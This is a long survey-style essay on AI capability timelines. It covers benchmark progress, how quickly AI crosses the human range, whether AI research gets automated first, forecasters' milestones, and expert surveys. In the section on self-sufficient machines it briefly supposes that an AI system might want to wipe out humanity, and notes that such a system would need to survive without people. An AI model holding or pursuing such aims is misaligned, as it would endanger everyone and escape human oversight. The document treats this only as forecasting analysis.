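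AI Impacts (2020) also gives about twenty years for StarCraft, and Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) gives roughly the same for backgammon. Grace thought such records suggested that general AI would also take some time to get from minimum-wage competence to the level of an AI researcher.

### Months on recent tests

Scores on newer tests have risen much faster.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Human comparison |
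|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract picture puzzles | 3.0%, May 2025 | 72.9%, February 2026 | 60% for the average person |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | People can solve every game |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42, 2024 | 35 of 42, 2025 | Gold medal: 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level problems | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | None |

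Some of the tests changed along the way. The 5% on FrontierMath that QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) was a score on the original 50 Tier 4 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. These errors can't explain the rise in scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean only about 9% on the rest.

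For ARC-AGI-3, both scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness, so the difference between it and the 0.5% reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports the olympiad scores. The seven-point gain from 2024 to 2025 understates the improvement because the conditions became stricter. In 2024, people first translated the problems into a formal language, and Google DeepMind's systems spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025, models read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit.

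None of the four rows shows how long AI took to go from the level of the median person to that of the best. On ARC-AGI-2, models overtook the average person within nine months, but there is no comparable score for the best person. The median adult would score close to zero at the olympiad or on FrontierMath. A model that solved 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 was presumably already ahead of nearly everybody, so the next fourteen months cover only the top of the human range and beyond. In Go, the last stretch to the best player was also short.

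Several tests together give a rough timeline for mathematics as a whole. GPT-4, released in March 2023, fell well short of an educated adult at ordinary mathematics. Models earned olympiad gold in mid-2025, and Astra scored nearly full marks on research-level problems by September 2026. This progress took three and a half years, compared with at least 21 in chess. However, the research problems have answers that software can check, and solving them is a different skill from choosing a problem worth solving.

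*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* reaches a similar figure, five years from average people to top performers, by placing groups of people on Epoch AI's index. On technical and scientific tests, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025, and they are projected to pass top performers in October 2027. The study left out eight of 38 benchmarks to keep the scale consistent, mostly because their tasks were easy for people but hard for AI. On the index's four-axis version, models have already passed every human group in scientific knowledge, so the step from expert to top performer may have been quicker than projected.

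Margondai and colleagues estimate that AI took one to two years to cross each expert baseline. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He also pointed out that this took about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. In text-based technical skills, then, the crossing has taken years rather than a day or several decades.

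### Why crossings may be faster now

Programmers built chess and draughts programs separately, and a better chess program didn't make draughts programs better. A language model, by contrast, learns many skills in the same training run. A commenter on Grace's 2015 essay added that a chess rating combines general ability with years of practice. Much of the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster may come from that practice, which a general model doesn't have to repeat from scratch for each new subject.

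Grace estimated that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time the available computing power doubled. At that rate, the 1,382 points between the average player and the best take 23 to 46 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years through cheaper chips alone, that is 46 to 92 years, though real programs got there sooner because their algorithms improved too. Developers can also shorten the time by spending more, since ten times the spending provides more than three doublings at once. Grace also guessed, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would be worth about 300 points. A system that gained that much from each doubling in scale would need fewer than five doublings.

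Developers also choose which skills to focus on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but all three mostly cover programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both, and software can check the answers, so progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

Part of the apparent speed comes from how people design benchmarks. A new test is of little use if models already pass it, so its designers pick problems just beyond what current models can do. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while they are in the middle of its range, and that they pass through the middle quickly. On the index's S-shaped curve, a model's ability has to rise by 5.9/*a* points for its score to go from 5% to 95%, where *a* is the steepness of the curve.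 If ability grows by a steady 15 points a year, a test that is steep (*a* = 0.3) because its problems are all about equally hard goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 1.3 years. A test with a wide spread of difficulty (*a* = 0.1) takes 3.9 years.

Chess ratings cover everyone from beginners to champions, so they behave like the second kind of test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is closer to the first. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that AI scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose 30 percentage points in one year, and that AI systems now get near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to last for years.

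### Skills missing from the records

A reader of Alexander's post remarked that people only stage contests between humans and computers when both sides have a chance, so there are no matches in compiling spreadsheets. Machines went from useless to unbeatable at arithmetic too quickly for anyone to record decades of progress. Leaving out such skills makes the move from median to best human performance look slower than it is. Relying on popular games may have the same effect, since people like games that reward practice, and practice widens the gap between the average player and the best.

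Leaving out unfinished crossings does the opposite. Suppose machines reach the median in ten skills at the same time, then take 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years to pass the best person. Twenty years after machines reach the median, a researcher would find four completed crossings, with an average of 12.5 years. The true average for all ten is 27.5 years. Handling objects is one unfinished crossing, and AI Impacts placed robots at the slow, fumbling end of the human range on some tasks.

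Many skills also lack a benchmark below expert level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* aimed to measure how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the average, and from the average to superhuman. But researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so the paper instead examined the advantages that people and programs have over each other in each task.

### One measured profile

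*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how uneven a single model's abilities can be. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human thinking into ten areas taken from psychologists' research on intelligence tests. Each area is worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
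|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics but nothing for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and keeping it, such as the plot of a film or a user's corrections. For any single ability, AI must by definition reach the median before it passes experts, but this order doesn't hold across abilities. A forecaster who expected AI to reach the median at everything before it passed experts at anything would have been wrong about GPT-5, and more so about Astra.

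The scale stops at the educated adult, so it can't show how far above that level a model is. GPT-5 scores 10 for mathematics, and so would a model with almost full marks on FrontierMath.

Extrapolating from the totals would also be misleading. At 30 points in 29 months, models would gain the remaining 43 by early 2029, but the scores for storing memories, retrieval and speed didn't change at all. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every area the same weight. Under equal weighting, a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories earns nine points from the two, though it may be odd to call anything generally intelligent if it can't retain what it learns. Reynolds adds that models make up for poor memory storage with long context windows (the text they can read at once) or by looking things up. Using the lowest of the ten scores instead would give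 both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide all the progress between them.

Astra would probably now earn more than 7 for reasoning about new problems, judging by its results on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed genuinely new problems among people's decisive advantages, along with reliability over long tasks, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and learning from few examples. September's results make the advantage on new problems look less secure.

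Unevenness within a skill may also explain why machines can spend years at roughly human level. Alexander suggested this for self-driving cars, which in 2017 he thought already reacted faster than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Suppose a typical driver has ten crashes over some long distance, five from slow reactions and five from misjudging unusual conditions. A car with perfect reactions that has nine crashes in unusual conditions would look like a slightly above-average driver, although no human drives like that. Its reactions can't improve any further, so to become much safer than people it has to get better at handling unusual conditions.

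*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects to the idea of a single line from subhuman to superhuman. It argues that intelligence can't be said to grow exponentially if it has no linear ordering. This is a good reason to date AI's crossing of the human range separately for each skill, as AI Impacts did.

### Expert scores and ordinary jobs

A job combines many skills, so high scores on several professional tasks may be weak evidence of when AI can do the whole job. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work from across the US economy, has 1,320 tasks that take an expert seven hours each on average. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts soon after the benchmark came out. As of February 2026, however, AI's effect on the economy was still muted.

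Slow adoption by firms could account for this, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Epoch's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks they can score quickly and regularly, which favours tidy, self-contained ones. To look at messier work, one of Epoch's staff spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from their own job. Slow adoption can't explain the results, because no employer was holding back their use of AI.

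One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but its predictions differed greatly from the real model's and some features were missing. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results a writer supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started over.

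AI did worst at the third and dullest task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. This takes the writer about two hours. Claude had trouble copying and pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

| Task | Even chance that AI succeeds first time |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website | Late 2027 |
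| Publish the finished article | Mid-2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

These dates are the writer's guesses, and the trial covers one person's job, with tasks chosen to be hard for AI. Some of the trial is out of date because AI has become a good deal better at using computers, though Astra still failed more than half of the office workflows in AutomationBench seven months later. The writer found it easier to write the article than to rebuild the website, but expects AI to manage the website first, partly because developers can measure progress more easily in code than in prose.

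Success at all three tasks wouldn't make the writer redundant, because the work would shift to whatever AI still does badly. Epoch's staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If Claude wrote better ones, they would spend more effort on understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. When AI can do the job would then depend on a skill that nobody had thought to list.

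## Will AI research be automated before other work?

An AI researcher's job mixes tasks that AI already does well with tasks it does badly. Yet many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research years before it can do most other jobs, mainly for four reasons. Researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so an AI doesn't need a body to replace them. Some of their results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. AI developers know this work better than any other, so they can write practice tasks and recognise good answers without hiring outside specialists. Developers also have a strong motive to automate their own work first, because an AI that does AI research helps to build its successor.

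Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory with an AI that could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that this workforce could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. If they are right, most other milestones would follow soon after the automation of research, however difficult they look today.

### The parts of a researcher's job

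*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies already use AI throughout their research, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. The strength of this evidence depends on which parts of the work AI does.

O*NET's task lists are too coarse to show whether AI research will be automated before other work. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there, analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions, covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty narrower tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and data sets, running training jobs and finished models, analysing results, and communicating them.

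Epoch's researchers rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At level 2, a person does most of the work with AI's help. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. They say these ratings are quite subjective, and warn that AI may end up doing research differently from people. For example, AIs might never need to write each other memos.

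Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who ran the trials with large software projects, looked at which parts of AI research an AI can easily check for itself.

| Cheap and easy to check | Expensive or hard to check |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment | Speeding up a full-size training run, since every check needs an expensive run |
| Building internal tools with a clear specification | Choosing experiments and interpreting their results |
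| Testing prompts and agent software against a cheap benchmark | Judging whether a practice environment for reinforcement learning is sound |

Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of the research AI companies do today belongs wholly in the left-hand column. An AI that excelled only at those tasks would speed research up moderately, and then other work would limit the company's progress. This weakens the second of the four reasons. Programming to a clear specification is easy to check in any software company, and the work specific to AI research falls mostly in the right-hand column.

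### Cotra's six milestones

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who works at METR, described in 2026 three stages of automation for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce something, however little, without people. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as removing human players would for anyone trying to win the most chess games per dollar.

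No major sector has clearly reached adequacy. Farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yield without modern machines, but they would lose all of it without people, because no one would run the machines.

Suppose a laboratory's people and AIs together make 100 units of progress a year, and the people alone would make 40. The stage then depends on how much progress the AIs could make alone.

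| Progress the AIs would make alone | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below adequacy |
| 1 | Adequacy |
| 41 | Parity |
| More than 75 | "Full automation", as Cotra defined it in an earlier post |
| More than 100 | Supremacy |

Within one sector, the stages are nested. A sector can't reach parity without adequacy, because if the AIs alone would produce nothing, removing the people would eliminate all output, and removing the AIs couldn't reduce output by more than that. The order between sectors is a forecast. Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems. She expects AI to pass all three research stages before any of the production ones.

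She wouldn't be shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, but thinks it is more likely to do so in the next couple of years. If agents replaced every researcher today, she expects they would get stuck within weeks, though tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance research slightly over several years. The date will be hard to establish because no company would hand its research to AIs that were barely adequate.

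Cotra expects research parity to take another couple of years, and Greenblatt reports that her median date for it is early 2030. A company would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn new skills, including how to run robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. Production parity would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her median date for production parity is mid-2032.

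Cotra judges that these gaps would be short because she assumes that a thousandfold increase in researchers would greatly speed up research, and that the resulting AIs would quickly learn to do physical work. Critics dispute both assumptions.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a longer chain of milestones and a mathematical model that connects them.

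| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI matches the best human researcher's judgement and makes all human researchers unnecessary |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional |

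The group used to forecast the automated coder mainly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The group's members give most weight to the speed-up, and a simple version of that method fits in one formula. If programmers now work *u* times as fast with AI, the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then

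wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Subtracting 1 from a speed-up leaves only the gain from AI, since a speed-up of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the current speed-up from AI, which nobody knows well. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at a factor of about 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study measured a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.04 would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought its measurement was too low because programmers who expected to gain from AI were less willing to take part.

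After coding, the next stage in the model concerns research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. An automated coder lets a company set up experiments much faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them. The time from automated coder to superhuman researcher therefore depends on how much faster coding helps, how good AI's taste already is by then, and how quickly that taste improves.

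Once AI does all the research, better AIs do better research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the useful research that the AIs do per month. If every new doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months, the third takes 3.4, and ten take less than two years in total. If every new doubling needs 2.5 times as much, each takes longer than the last, and ten take nearly 17 years. In the group's simulations, the time from superhuman researcher to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, and in some runs progress stalls until more computing power is available. In the August version, a better training method helps only after someone has trained a new model with it, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely.

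In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Another member, Brendan Halstead, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A commenter on the August update noted that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, so Kokotajlo apparently expects it within about a year of the automated coder.

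Lifland is more cautious about how quickly one level will follow another. In December 2025, the model with his settings gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. But the inputs to each were largely his own guesses, and the group concedes that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards answers they already held. All three methods also draw on the same few companies' recent growth. The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled the automation of research. That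 shift is a better sign of the uncertainty than the agreement between the methods. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, but this summer OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release.

### How far apart the milestones are

Greenblatt's medians are later than Cotra's and further apart. His median is early 2031 for AI research parity and late 2034 for his nearest equivalent to production parity, which also requires AI to be able to win wars. He gives research parity about a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and about 26% to a stricter version in which dismissing all the people would slow research by only 5%, so he evidently thinks the stricter version would follow soon after parity.

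Greenblatt warns against estimating the wait between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. His medians for research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years (assuming that parity comes before 2035). The two figures can differ because each step has some chance of taking very long. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 9 years, and the next step another 1, 2 or 6. The medians are 4 and 2 years, but the nine possible totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 11 and 15, and their median is 8. A forecaster with these beliefs would publish median dates four years apart while expecting a median wait of two. Cotra's medians for research parity and production parity are two and a half years apart, which probably overstates the wait she expects for the same reason.

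Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might affect economic growth, measured the gap differently in a model he published in 2023. He divided AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. He then asked how much more effective computing power (the amount used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the tasks to AI that can do all of them. If it took 10,000 times as much, for example, and effective computing power grew tenfold a year, the transition would take four years, or 2.7 years if partial automation raised the growth to thirtyfold a year. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, starting when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work.

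One could also measure the interval from when AI can do 20% of AI research. If research reaches that mark before the rest of the economy, as Cotra expects, this interval is longer, though it ends on the same day. Claims about how fast AI will cross the human range are hard to compare because people start counting at different points, and a later start makes the interval shorter. Davidson starts when AI can do a fifth of the work, the AI Futures Project when it can do all the coding, and Greenblatt when it is worth more than all the researchers together.

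### The slowest part of the work

Critics of a rapid research takeoff often cite Amdahl's law, the rule that whatever part of a job doesn't get faster limits the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does that share 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
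|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

One argument in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the *AI 2027* forecasts, applies Amdahl's law to AI research. If AI barely helps with ten activities that together make up 1% of the work, research can go at most about 100 times faster, even with perfect AI for everything else.

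Computing power is the most obvious limit. Adding a million automated researchers would not give a laboratory more chips. Small experiments need little computing power, but a trick that works in a small model may not work in a large one, and fitting it into a leading model takes considerable skill. Full-size experiments are more informative, but they need so much computing power that a company can run only a few. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. It says that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear.

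Erdil disputes that AI research will be automated before other work. He and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's value will come from broad automation. In their view, researchers need many skills besides abstract reasoning, so by the time AI can do their whole job, it will be able to do many other jobs too. Erdil also expects AI to master mathematics and software before plumbing. The two views are compatible because the second is about kinds of work, and the last few tasks in a researcher's job to be automated may be quite unlike mathematics or software.

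Amdahl's law can't establish Erdil's order, though, because it applies to every occupation. Accountants and lawyers also have tasks that AI does badly. Whether AI research is automated first depends on whether its hardest remaining task is easier for AI than the hardest remaining tasks in other jobs, and on how much effort developers put into automating it. Developers will put more effort into automating AI research than into automating most jobs.

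The forecasters who expect a fast takeoff have several replies. One is that very good judgement about which experiments to run can partly make up for slow experiments, which the contributor who cited Amdahl's law concedes. Lifland thinks that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would move towards research that needs less computing power. Greenblatt believes that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, which fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up greatly. Even if AI improved only at easily checked tasks, doing them a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, he expects that research would still accelerate enormously, probably by some route that nobody uses today.

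In another reply, the contributor suggests reading each *AI 2027* milestone as describing AI's weakest relevant skill, so that a superhuman coder has to beat every engineer at every engineering task, including the slowest. Engineering bottlenecks then delay the milestone but can't reduce the engineering speed-up once AI has reached it. This makes the forecasts of what happens afterwards easier to defend, but it also makes the early dates harder to believe.

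The dispute therefore depends largely on research taste, and there is little evidence about taste. Greenblatt thinks AI is still years behind the best experts. Halstead counters with preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. Those results were unpublished as of August and cover only tasks with checkable answers, which should be the easiest for AI.

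### What the companies report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

According to OpenAI's own records, by mid-August its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. But running time doesn't measure output, and one person can leave several agents running at once, so three times the hours doesn't mean agents do as much research as people.

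In these records, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch's taxonomy and found growth in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the work. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide when to scale up a system, so it is fair to describe the agents as interns in the ordinary sense.

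Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is also level 4 on Epoch's scale, at which a person still supervises and approves the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that research became 26% faster, because Claude may be leading work that was already quick.

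Outside estimates of the speedup from AI are lower than the companies' usage figures might suggest. METR's central estimate was that AI had only about doubled Anthropic's pace. In the spring, Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, a company would get the same gain if AI did about 41% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest.

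None of these figures is enough to determine whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. That depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research and how much harder each further gain is to find. The companies' figures are mainly evidence about the speedup.

### Machines that need no people

AI production comes after AI research in Cotra's order. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes another milestone for this stage, the point when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without people. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. The AIs would have to repair their own machines, run their own power plants, and mine quartz and turn it into chips. She cares about the date partly because an AI system that wanted to wipe out humanity would presumably have to be able to survive without people.

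In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee argues from simple robots that machines can take years to spread even when they work. Six years before the interview he wrote about Starship, whose wheeled, box-shaped robots were delivering lunches at a university. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he doesn't think they lacked any major technical breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's self-driving cars work too, and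 he expects them to take years to replace most taxis. Humanoid robots will need to do far more, and they won't be profitable if they go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor.

They also disagree about why today's humanoid robots are of so little use. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Robot fingers don't heal, and they lack anything close to the human sense of touch, which lets people feel how hard they are gripping something. AI progress would make many existing robots useful fairly quickly if Cotra is right, but if Lee is right, each new generation of hardware would still take years to design, test and make cheaply.

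The number of robots also matters. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, and Lee of 100 million or a billion. If factories built 10,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra's ten-year forecast fits millions of robots, but not 100 million or a billion unless AI speeds up the building of factories. Recent growth is weak evidence of the likely pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that humanoid production has grown quickly from a tiny base, but that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

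Lee's other argument is about unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. The profit argument is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers that chip factories depend on. For those, she relies on general-purpose robots and cites the precedent of language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time.

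Lee and Cotra disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work it can't. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be at each mine and each broken cable. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. She also allows that superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines instead. That would reverse the usual order, because superintelligence would arrive before machines could do an ordinary repair job.

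### Past the best people

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from human level to superintelligence. He measures from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, even if a different AI is best in each field. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. He argues that in many domains AI has already gone from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the distance from expert to beyond genius is smaller.

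Alexander also expects AI to surpass human geniuses before businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. If he is right, someone who waits for AI to do most jobs before worrying about superintelligence will start worrying too late.

Whether the last stretch is shorter depends on where superintelligence begins. Beating the best person may take little longer than matching the best experts, but the AI Futures Project's definition requires much more, as chess suggests. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster. If that is about the level of the median professional, the best human rating of 2882 is 382 points higher, and superintelligence at chess would begin twice that far above the best human, at about 3646. Programs were rated 2902 in 2006 and gained about 47 points a year after that, so they would have reached 3646 around 2022, about 16 years after passing the best person.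 They had taken about 21 years to go from average player to champion, so the last stretch would have been only a little shorter. Chess programs, however, did not help design their successors.

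## What forecasters expect and how their ordering has fared

Cotra expects AI to run AI research before it can run mines and factories. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave nearly the opposite order. They expected AI to replace truck drivers first, surgeons much later and AI researchers near the end.

### The order that AI researchers give

Katja Grace has led four of these surveys, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Respondents gave three estimates for each milestone, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The survey's date for a milestone is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

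The table shows how many years after 2016 the respondents expected machines to do four jobs better and more cheaply than people, grouped by where the respondents took their first degree.

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| Every job | 131 | 169 | 104 |

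The three groups disagreed about dates by up to 65 years but put the milestones in almost the same order. The forecasts in the Asian column are inconsistent, because they have machines able to do every job five years before they can do an AI researcher's. Only 97 people in the whole survey answered the question about every job, so the regional figures are rough.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they asked some of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematics drew the most answers, 91, followed by the sciences with 77. Researchers may be right that their own job is exceptionally hard to automate, but people also know the difficult parts of their own work best, so electricians might well have named electricians.

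Developments since then favour Cotra's order. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI, and that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. AI hasn't replaced AI researchers, but it does much more of their work than it does of surgeons' work.

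The 2023 respondents also dated 39 separate tasks. They expected most of them to become feasible within ten years, including building a payment website from scratch, folding laundry and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by a hit artist. Six tasks had later dates:

| Task | Years after 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
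| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

The forecasters expected a robot that could do an electrician's work before an AI that could produce publishable mathematics. Ordering tasks by how easily software can practise them would give the reverse, because a computer can check a formal proof but can't easily simulate the inside of a house's walls.

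Respondents placed superintelligence well after human-level AI. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty. The 10% figure hadn't changed since 2016, although researchers had changed their forecast dates for human-level AI.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

The surveys include two questions about when all work could be automated. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that covers every task. The other is about full automation of labour (FAOL), when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to the questions.

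| Survey | People answering | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 for HLMI, 97 for FAOL | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 461 and 202 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 1,714 and 774 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

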